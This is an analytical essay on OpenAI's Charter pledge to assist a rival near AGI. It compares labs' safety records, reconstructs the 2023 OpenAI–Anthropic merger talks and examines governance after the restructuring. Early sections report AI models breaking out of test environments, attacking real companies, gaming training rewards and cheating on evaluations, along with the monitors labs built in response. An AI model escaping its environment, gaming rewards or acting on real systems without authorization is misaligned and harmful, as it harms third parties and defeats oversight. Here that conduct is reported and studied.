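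Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed several failures for the models' attacks on real systems. An outside tester had misconfigured its environment and left internet access open, and Anthropic had relied mostly on that one layer of defence. Its preliminary investigation also pointed to two faults in the models. They may have explained away signs that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

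Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier reports on its models, yet it still ran tests in which a single configuration error could let a model act on real systems. That is a serious lapse for a company that wants others to trust it with far more powerful AI.

Its response was better. It paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier environments it uses for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. It also published some unflattering details, including that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training environments.

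Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's pause lasted longer but covered only the riskier environments, so it is hard to say which company gave up more. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies blamed part of the trouble on reinforcement learning and had built similar monitoring tools. OpenAI's tool triggers an automatic pause if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes.

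Some of Anthropic's precautions came before the breaches. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards a model could game. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, privacy and reliability, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

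Anthropic then tested whether this work had mattered by training a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, whereas the publicly available models Anthropic tried did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports Anthropic's claim that cleaning up its training made its models safer. But Anthropic designed and reported the experiment itself, and the simulations can't show how much of the real misbehaviour came from flawed environments. Anthropic says cheating in training isn't the only cause.

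### The six-week delay

Anthropic's biggest apparent sacrifice was delaying the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, so that Anthropic could improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

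*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in general releases, but the quoted passage is about pretraining. A release pause immediately affects what Anthropic can sell, while a pretraining delay affects it months later.

Six weeks is longer than any lead Anthropic has had over OpenAI in Epoch's figures. Without a long lead, Anthropic probably did more than its scaling policy required. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety work and fixed over 18,000 internal security issues.

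It is less clear how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, a reader called Archimedes wondered whether the delay was "safety-washing". Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and could use the same time and computing power for later stages of their training, which would make the delay part of the normal cycle. Another reader replied that an insider would probably blow the whistle if Anthropic used the announcement as cover. OpenAI had also stopped some of its training that autumn, so the delay put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than it would have a few months earlier.

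Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares, on the market for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise makes it harder to call the delay a large commercial sacrifice, but it doesn't prove that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, because share prices rise for many reasons and a real sacrifice can also reassure investors.

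Anthropic could also change course. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. According to WPXI, he said the delay would be extended if safety progress wasn't good enough by January. An extension would be better evidence that Anthropic is safety-conscious than the original six-week delay, because the company would be choosing to wait beyond the planned pause.

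### Would Anthropic use the time well?

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He thought an extra year or two now, before AI reaches critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the danger. OpenAI's assist clause offered a rival extra time for the same purpose.

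He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" so they could check its training as well as its finished models. METR's review that autumn showed that such access can produce results the company might not like. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the labs have let evaluators in without giving them everything the labs promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

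A deeper objection is to Anthropic's reason for existing. Amodei says Anthropic can push other developers towards better practices by competing with them, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He concedes that this works best if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. According to thezvi, this strategy draws everyone into a race to build superintelligence while the safety practices they copy remain badly inadequate.

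Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but thezvi doesn't see how it would find that out in time. Anthropic's scaling policy also no longer sets a fixed point at which it must stop. If OpenAI assisted Anthropic, it would therefore be relying heavily on the judgement of a few people there. But OpenAI also relies heavily on a few people's judgement, since its own leaders can override its internal safety advisory group, according to the Future of Life Institute.

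### How Anthropic compares with OpenAI

The institute's index is the broadest public comparison. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a C+ for Anthropic and a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gave the underlying scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A), as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind.

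Anthropic led in five of the six areas, and OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader range of tests and used a variety of outside testers. Anthropic's overall lead isn't huge. If one of the seven reviewers had graded it a full letter lower in every area, its score would have fallen by about 0.14, more than a third of its lead over OpenAI. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

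It collected evidence only until 3 June 2026, so the scores reflect Anthropic's weaker scaling policy but not that summer's disclosures or the pauses that followed. The institute has also campaigned for a pause in AI development since 2023, so it may care more about broken pause pledges than OpenAI would.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better in most respects, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but were worse than o3 at resisting some attempts to trick them. On a test of factual accuracy,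 the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused far fewer but got more answers wrong.

Neither company came out clearly safer. The models are old now, but the exercise shows that the two competitors could trust each other with some access.

A newer comparison by Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, favours OpenAI on one measure, how often models cheat to get a good score instead of doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Gray Swan has a connection to OpenAI that is relevant to this result. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay or halt model releases. Gray Swan says it funds these evaluations itself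 and controls the findings.

OpenAI could also argue that Anthropic's approach is out of date. The Free Press Journal reports that Altman considers scaling policies too focused on the release of finished models. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an argument that a step is safe enough, before training runs it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman also wrote that competitive pressure should never justify recklessness, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise to delay only when it is ahead. But OpenAI has weakened its own pause pledges, so it would struggle to criticize Anthropic for this.

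By the relative standard, Anthropic was probably safety-conscious enough in late 2026, since it was about as careful as OpenAI and perhaps somewhat more. It also has a reasonable claim to share OpenAI's mission, although the institute's reviewers criticised some of its military work. Nothing Altman has said in public suggests that he trusts Amodei enough to help him win.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has a weaker case. Its safety framework covers manipulation, misalignment and the use of new models inside the company, which the Future of Life Institute counted in its favour. But the institute couldn't tell who inside Google can stop a release without top executives' approval. If nobody can, Hassabis's views on safety matter less than they seem to, because he would need Google's leaders to agree to a costly delay.

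Google's handling of its breaches also looks worse than Anthropic's. According to KTVU, Google reported in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. If Google understood in May what had happened, it kept quiet for about four months. It also doesn't appear to have announced a training delay like Anthropic's.

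Google's models do well on some tests. In Gray Swan's results, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material they read, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, respectively. But Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases on the other test. Flash is one of Google's lighter models, so this may be weak evidence about its best ones.

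On values, Google would be an awkward partner for OpenAI, because it is one of the world's largest companies and OpenAI was meant to avoid concentrating power. Google could answer that it already gives billions of people access to its products. But OpenAI was founded to beat Google, so it would still need a good reason to help.

### The remaining developers

Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, may be the best fit for the clause, judging by its stated goals. It said at its founding that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. But outsiders have very little to test because the company has no products, and the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade it, so its claim rests mostly on Sutskever's reputation.

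xAI would almost certainly fail. It dropped from fourth to seventh in the institute's index with a failing grade, and the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. After Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, it would hardly pass on trust either. Meta rose to fourth place and has a published safety framework, but the reviewers criticised it for suppressing dissent. In August it disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company during a test, much as Anthropic's had.

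The leading Chinese developers in the index, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had no published safety frameworks. The reviewers thought the companies' ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation, and called leaving the gravest risks to the government "complete passivity". DeepSeek got a failing grade. An earlier edition, which Fortune (2025) covered, had given each of the three a D or D-. One argument that these companies are value-aligned is that they let anyone download many of their models, which shares AI more broadly than OpenAI does. But they can't withdraw a downloaded model if it turns out to be dangerous.

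## The merger talks between OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2023

As far as the public knows, OpenAI came closest to joining forces with one of these rivals over a weekend in November 2023. Its directors, who had just dismissed Altman, talked to Anthropic about a merger that would have put Amodei in charge. The talks failed within days, and the people involved still disagree about how they began.

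### From Altman's dismissal to his return

OpenAI's board had six members that autumn. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were independent directors. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. At the independent directors' request, he wrote them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He described all this under oath on 1 October 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. An online post, *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, reproduces part of his testimony.

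The directors had already fallen out over Anthropic. In October 2023, Toner co-published a paper that, according to Fortune (2024), portrayed Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. She says Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Sutskever thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish such a paper, and at one point supported removing her. A month later, he and Toner both voted to remove Altman.

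The board announced Altman's dismissal on Friday 17 November, saying he "was not consistently candid" (Robson, 2023, *Google-backed Anthropic's CEO declines OpenAI's offer for merger*). In December, Toner said the issue was a lack of trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). So the directors do not seem to have dismissed Altman to slow a race, or because they thought someone else was about to build AGI.

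The talks with Anthropic probably took place the next day, although Sutskever said it might have been Sunday. He testified that the directors first held a call among themselves, in which Toner told the others about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. A second call followed with Dario Amodei, his sister and co-founder Daniela, and at least one other person from Anthropic. Sutskever remembered that they were excited about the idea but raised practical challenges.

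On Sunday the board hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger* reported that the board turned to Shear only after Amodei refused and after it had approached Nat Friedman, formerly of GitHub, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. If that order is right, the board fired Altman, offered Amodei the job and received his refusal in about two days.

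By Monday, Altman had agreed to join Microsoft and nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees had threatened to quit. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, was one of them, and he later voted to reinstate him. The board gave in later that week, Altman returned, and Toner and McCauley left.

### Who approached whom

The Information first reported the merger talks that Monday, citing one person with direct knowledge. That person said the board had approached Amodei about a merger as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. Amodei quickly turned down the job because of his position at Anthropic, and it was unclear whether the merger idea had led to serious discussion. Reuters, in a report carried by TechCentral, cited two people "briefed on the matter", who also said that the board had approached Amodei and that he declined both the job and the merger.

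Sutskever's testimony, which became public in November 2025, was less definite about who made first contact. He said he didn't know whether Toner had reached out to Anthropic or Anthropic to her, but added that "they reached out with a proposal". This could mean that Anthropic began the talks, or that someone at OpenAI made the first call and Anthropic answered with a proposal. The second reading would be consistent with the 2023 reports.

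He was "very unhappy" about the idea and "really did not want" a merger, but when a lawyer asked why, he said only that he didn't want to. He recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The discussions lasted "extremely briefly" and ended because Anthropic raised some practical obstacles.

Soon after the transcript came out, Toner wrote in a public post that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen" (reproduced in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*). She also disputed his recollection that the other directors had supported a merger. She did not deny that the call took place or say who had arranged it.

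Marketing AI Institute also wrote that Sutskever had identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger. The transcript doesn't support this, because Sutskever left open who made contact and named Toner only as the director most supportive of the merger.

The case went to trial in the spring of 2026, and on 11 May Sutskever confirmed that the remaining directors had met Anthropic about a merger under Anthropic's leadership. He now said he was "not excited" about it, according to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*. In recorded testimony shown to the court, Toner was asked about Amodei as a possible chief executive and called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*, which relays The Verge's coverage. This is compatible with her earlier post, since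 a director can consider an option without supporting it.

Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos* is a machine-written summary of another outlet's article and may contain mistakes. It says Toner testified about a late-night call on a merger under Amodei, held while OpenAI's whole executive team was threatening to resign. It also says Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was no longer willing to stay on as interim chief executive, which pushed the board towards more extreme options. McCauley said Murati got cold feet after the staff revolted.

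| Account | Who made contact | Whether the other directors were in favour | How the talks ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information, 2023 | OpenAI's board | Doesn't say | Amodei turned down the job |
| Reuters, via TechCentral, 2023 | OpenAI's board | Doesn't say | Amodei declined the job and the merger |
| Sutskever, 2025 | Toner or Anthropic, he didn't know which | More than he was | Anthropic raised practical obstacles |
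| Toner's post, 2025 | Not Toner | Disputes that they were | Doesn't say |

The differing accounts of how the talks ended probably don't conflict, since Anthropic's leaders could have been excited on the call, then thought of the obstacles and declined. On who approached whom first, the 2023 reports deserve somewhat more weight than Sutskever's memory, because their sources spoke within days and he admitted he didn't know. But those sources were anonymous, and people close to either company had reasons to say the other made the first approach.

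Sutskever has a financial interest in OpenAI. CNA reported that his stake was worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial, and in the deposition he guessed that OpenAI was paying his legal fees. OpenAI's lawyer asked him about the merger just after leading him through Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Her questions suggested that Toner had favoured Anthropic all along. These circumstances may explain why so much of the testimony is about Toner and so little is about D'Angelo and McCauley, but they don't make his account false.

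KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI. The verdict concerned Musk's claims about OpenAI's conduct and did not settle who had called whom.

### Testing the talks against the clause

GPT-4 still led every rival's model, and Anthropic did not draw level until early 2024. No one is known to have argued that Anthropic was within two years of AGI, and the large survey of researchers that autumn pointed to a much later date for any company. Anthropic therefore failed at least one of the clause's four conditions and almost certainly two.

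Anthropic had a better case on values and safety. Toner had praised its safety work in print, and directors who considered making Amodei chief executive must have found him at least acceptable. But they were desperate and considered several other people for the job that weekend, so their interest in him is weak evidence that they saw Anthropic as the kind of project the Charter describes.

Sutskever may have trusted Amodei less. According to Sutskever's memo, Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired before he left the company. Sutskever testified that these conditions seemed unfair to him and that Altman should have rejected them outright. According to a press report quoted by Willison (2023), the researchers who later founded Anthropic had also asked the board to push Altman out, and left when that failed. This history is an obvious possible reason for Sutskever's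 opposition to the merger, though he didn't give it as one.

The proposal also reversed the roles in the assist clause, under which OpenAI would put its people and computing power at the disposal of a company that was ahead of it. In November 2023 OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic, and the proposal would have given Anthropic control of it. The talks look more like the merger that OpenAI said in 2019 it was willing to make, but OpenAI's aim then was to avoid a race, whereas the directors in 2023 needed someone to run the company.

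A merger would still have removed one competitor. Anthropic matched GPT-4 about three and a half months after that weekend, and Google did so after about six. Combining OpenAI and Anthropic might therefore have given the merged company two or three extra months before the next rival reached GPT-4's level, provided its staff stayed and kept working.

Nobody cites the Charter in Sutskever's testimony about the talks, in Toner's post or in the Reuters report. Someone may have brought it up in private, especially as Amodei had reportedly pushed for the assist clause. But to rely on the clause, a director would have had to claim that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, which it wasn't.

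The discussions came closest to the Charter's reasoning in an argument about OpenAI's mission. After the firing, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled that she put it even more bluntly. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that these were not among them.

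Toner had a point, because the Charter allows for someone else to complete OpenAI's mission, so the company can't treat its survival as the goal. But OpenAI's collapse would have fulfilled the mission only if its people and technology had ended up somewhere suitable, and that weekend most of them seemed to be heading for Microsoft.

### Microsoft, the staff and the lack of time

Sutskever said he didn't know what the practical obstacles were. Marketing AI Institute reasonably guesses that they were probably the complex agreements both companies had with investors. The Decoder noted that Google and Amazon had stakes of up to $6 billion in Anthropic, which would have complicated a merger for Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer and a competitor of both. According to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion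 in OpenAI since 2019.

The price would also have been awkward. The Decoder put OpenAI's valuation at $80 to $90 billion and said Anthropic had recently sought a valuation of $20 to $30 billion. In a merger at those prices, Anthropic's owners would have received between 18% and 27% of the combined company, while Anthropic's leaders would have run all of it. OpenAI's value was also falling sharply during the talks, so nobody could have determined a fair split.

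OpenAI's first outside investors had agreed in 2019 that the Charter came before their returns. That agreement might have stopped them from suing over a merger, but it couldn't stop Microsoft from offering jobs to Altman and everyone who wanted to follow him. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described his company as "below them, above them, around them", which she took to mean complete control (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). If OpenAI tried to assist a rival, an investor that objected could likewise hire the people needed to do it.

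Microsoft's offer had force because the staff were threatening to leave. Murati told the court that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Antena 3, relaying Forbes, adds that she feared researchers would go to rival labs, particularly Google DeepMind and xAI. A merger that drove them there would have strengthened developers that OpenAI did not want to help.

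Nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to quit over Altman's dismissal before the merger talks became public on Monday, so the threat doesn't show that they opposed a merger with Anthropic. Employees might react differently if a chief executive they trusted told them that a rival was close to AGI and that helping it was the safest course. They might also refuse, since many of them would be giving up shares and the chance to build AGI themselves. The events of 2023 don't show which they would do, but they do show that a board can't make OpenAI help a rival if the staff won't go along.

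Anthropic also needed a merger less than OpenAI's directors did. More than 100 OpenAI customers reportedly contacted Anthropic over the weekend, and it could hope to hire some of OpenAI's researchers without taking on the company's investors or disputes. OpenAI can fulfill its 2018 pledge only if the rival accepts its help, and Anthropic declined in the only known case where OpenAI discussed a merger with a frontier rival.

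The weekend left almost no time to work out the terms of a merger. Negotiators would have needed to settle ownership, computing contracts and who would report to whom, while the directors were also looking for a chief executive and trying to prevent a mass resignation. Sutskever called the process that led to Altman's dismissal rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience. A rival that met the Charter's trigger would typically leave OpenAI much longer to negotiate, perhaps two years, though the race would continue during the talks.

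## Who could invoke the pledge and what assisting a rival would involve

The nonprofit directors who spoke to Anthropic in November 2023 controlled all of OpenAI's business. Since October 2025 that business has been a separate company with ordinary shareholders, and a director who wanted to invoke the assist clause would have to deal with two boards. It isn't clear whether the company has to follow the clause, because that depends mostly on one sentence in an agreement with California.

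### How the Charter passed to the company

In 2018 the same organisation made the pledge and employed the researchers. It hadn't signed the Charter with a rival or anyone else, so nobody could have sued it for breach of contract. Delaware's attorney general might have been able to act, because the office represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits registered there. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The attorney general could have argued that directors who ignored the Charter were neglecting the mission.

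The pledge probably had its strongest legal support between 2019 and 2025, when investors had signed an agreement that the Charter came before their returns and the nonprofit still managed the business directly. But the agreement only protected OpenAI from its investors if it chose to keep the pledge, and gave no one the power to enforce it. The nonprofit also had few resources left to assist a rival. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, as the work moved to the business.

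Investors then wanted a more conventional company. As Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* recounts, the $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024 was to become debt unless it converted to one. That December OpenAI proposed to turn the nonprofit into a separate charity with no more say than a minority shareholder. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the proposal didn't mention the Charter, so the assist clause would have lapsed by default. (Not For Private Gain is a coalition of legal advocates and former OpenAI staff who opposed the plan.)

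The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent about a year negotiating changes. In the final version, the business became OpenAI Group PBC. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares and a special class of stock that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors.

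### Item 4 of the California memorandum

OpenAI made a numbered list of promises to California in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). In return, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object to the restructuring. Only item 4 concerns the Charter. In it, the company promises to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission".

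That could mean that OpenAI has to follow the Charter, or only that it has to keep it on its website.

The grammar supports the weaker meaning, because the company's duty is to "publish" and the rest of the sentence describes what it is publishing. The memorandum is much more specific about other duties. Item 11, for example, lets the Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum contains no comparable instruction about assisting a rival.

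Item 19 supports the same conclusion. It requires 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a cut in the rights of its special stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The list doesn't include a change to the Charter, so OpenAI could apparently delete the assist clause without warning the attorney general. (The word "charter" in Item 19 means the company's certificate of incorporation.) The attorney general could still object afterwards that OpenAI had promised to publish the Charter as it stood in October 2025. But Item 4 gives only the web address, so OpenAI could answer that it had promised to publish whatever text was there.

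The words "will use" support the stronger meaning. OpenAI told the attorney general which principles it would use, and he stated in the memorandum that he was relying on what OpenAI told him. It would be strange if OpenAI could then ignore those principles as long as it kept them online. Delaware's announcement is also firmer. It doesn't mention publishing and describes the company as "using the principles" in the Charter to carry out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got", as quoted by Not For Private Gain.

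The difference between the states may be smaller than it looks, since Delaware's announcement is a press release that summarises a formal statement. Not For Private Gain quotes California's wording and cites both states' documents for it. California Attorney General Bonta seems to have put less weight on the Charter. His announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), opens by saying he had secured the proper use of charitable assets, priority for safety and a commitment to stay in California.

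Not For Private Gain takes a position in between, arguing that OpenAI has "re-committed" to the assist clause, but that the clause would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, where OpenAI hasn't put it. The coalition's next report, Not For Private Gain (2026), describes item 4 in the main text as requiring the company to adopt the Charter as its principles, but in the table of commitments at the end as requiring the company to publish it.

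OpenAI doesn't seem to treat the Charter as its main guide. In a June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by five core principles" and linked to a set newer than the Charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) contrasts with the Charter. This isn't proof, since a company can have two sets of principles at once.

OpenAI probably has to do more than keep the Charter on its website. It would have trouble telling Bonta that it used the Charter's principles if it also announced that it would never assist anyone. But a judge would be unlikely to order OpenAI to help a specific competitor. The judge would first have to find that the competitor met all four conditions, one of which is a forecast, and then work out terms that the Charter leaves to "case-by-case agreements". A rival also couldn't sue under the memorandum, because Bonta and OpenAI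 are the only parties to it.

The Charter still gives regulators explicit, extensive language on safety that the mission doesn't. Fortune (2026) quotes Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, who notes that neither the foundation's mission nor the company's mentions safety explicitly, so "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it." The assist clause is the Charter's most concrete example of putting safety before winning.

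### California as an enforcer

Bonta has shown he will take OpenAI to court. On 16 November 2026 he sued the foundation and the company over the July cyberattack in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack came from a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

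Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues in part that OpenAI misled the public by promising safeguards it didn't keep up. A similar argument might work for the assist clause. If internal emails showed that OpenAI's leaders never intended to help a rival, Bonta could claim that leaving the pledge on the website misleads people, and he wouldn't need to settle what item 4 means. This is speculative, and a judge might doubt that such a heavily qualified pledge was likely to mislead the public.

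He would also need the emails. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If he can't get full records of a cyberattack that OpenAI has admitted, he is unlikely to get its private estimates of how close Anthropic is to AGI.

### Taking the pledge through two boards

Suppose some of OpenAI's researchers conclude in spring 2027 that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI and has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. No public document makes anyone responsible for telling the board. An executive or any director could raise it, or Anthropic could ask OpenAI to honor the pledge.

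The people most likely to raise the pledge are the two directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and sees the same information as its members, including anything further they get on AGI safety. The other is Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who was calling for a pause by November. He joined on 9 September 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company put online a year after the memorandum. His appointment met a requirement to add a second such director within a year, about six weeks before the deadline. The critics think OpenAI timed it for publicity after the Hugging Face attack. Even if they are right, the nonprofit's board now has a member from outside the company's board who takes short timelines seriously.

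The nonprofit's other nine directors sit on both boards. If a simple majority of the eleven can decide, Kolter and Christiano need at least four of those nine to agree with them.

Somebody would then have to check the researchers' forecast. The Safety and Security Committee is the natural choice, but its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. It would have to rely on OpenAI's employees, who would be judging whether to give up their own project. An outside evaluator such as METR could help if the rival gave it access.

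Under Item 8, the company's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests. On other issues, they can balance the two. Whether they could weigh shareholders' interests when deciding whether to assist a rival therefore depends on whether that is a safety decision or a business decision.

There is a good case for calling a decision to invoke the clause a safety decision, because OpenAI put the clause under the heading "Long-term safety" and justified it by the need for time to take precautions. But item 8 covers safety issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise". A director who opposed helping could argue that a rival's precautions are the rival's responsibility, and that handing over staff and computing power is an ordinary commercial transaction. The obvious reply is that OpenAI's own racing puts the rival under pressure.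 OpenAI hasn't published its view of what counts as safety and security, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to.

The committee could carry out part of the pledge itself. It has an approval right over the company's actions on safety and security, and it can halt releases. If it refused to approve every new model for as long as the race was dangerous, OpenAI would in effect stop competing at the frontier. But the committee couldn't use these powers to start assisting a rival, because they only let it block actions, not sign agreements with a competitor.

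The committee has made some use of its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit, that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said no one had pushed back. That is a good sign, but the company still expected to release those models eventually, so it had little reason to object.

If the company's board refused to help a rival, the foundation could replace the company's directors. This is the foundation's strongest power, but the two boards have mostly the same members, so the foundation's directors would largely be voting to remove themselves. OpenAI must train directors every year on which duties go with which board, but it's hard to imagine nine people voting one way as the company's directors and then the other way as the foundation's.

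Shareholders who object can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but only up to a third of the board in any twelve months, and the foundation would choose the replacements. If two-thirds means two-thirds of all common shares, and the foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to be in favour. That figure would fall to 78% if new share issues cut the foundation's holding to 15%.

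The foundation has money at stake as well. By September 2026 its shares were worth close to $200 billion. If assisting a rival halved the company's value, the foundation would lose about $100 billion, or 100 times what it had pledged in grants for the coming year. It also has a warrant for more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years, and such a rise is much less likely if a rival builds AGI first. The directors' duty is to the mission, not the size of the endowment, but some would surely argue that a poorer foundation could do less good.

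### The question OpenAI has not answered

Much of this would be clearer if OpenAI had published a procedure. In November 2025 the coalition Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose how it would carry out the assist clause. In September 2026 the coalition asked OpenAI to confirm whether it was still committed to the clause and to describe what it had done to prepare.

The coalition asked for the answer in OpenAI's first annual report on its mission. Item 17 of the memorandum requires the company to publish such reports at least once a year. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, but no report seems to have appeared by 4 December 2026. The memorandum sets no date, so the report was late if "annually" means within twelve months of the restructuring, but OpenAI had until the end of December if it means once in each calendar year.

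The report may not settle much when it comes. As Mint points out, a public benefit corporation's board decides what to report about the company's benefits and harms, and item 17 doesn't mention the Charter. OpenAI could meet the requirement by describing medical research and free ChatGPT accounts.

OpenAI could usefully name the people who track competitors' progress and the committee they report to. It could also say whether its contracts with investors and suppliers would let it help a competitor at all. Such an answer could be short and wouldn't have to reveal what OpenAI thinks of any particular rival.

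### From sharing research to merging

"Assisting" could mean anything from emailing a rival some test results to giving it the whole company. The table lists the main options, from easiest to hardest. The approvals it gives are inferences from the memorandum, which doesn't mention assisting rivals.

| Form of assistance | What the rival would gain | Whose approval OpenAI would probably need |
|---|---|---|
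| Sharing safety research | Better precautions, but no extra time | Management |
| Halting its own frontier models | Time, if no third developer is close | The company's board, or the Safety and Security Committee one release at a time |
| Lending staff | Skilled people for safety work | The company's board, or the foundation's |
| Lending computing power | Room to run more safety tests without slowing other work | The company's board and its suppliers |
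| Handing over models and methods | Whatever OpenAI does better | The company's board, and the foundation's if this counts as selling material assets |
| Merging | All of the above, and one competitor fewer | Both boards, shareholders and competition authorities, after notice to California |

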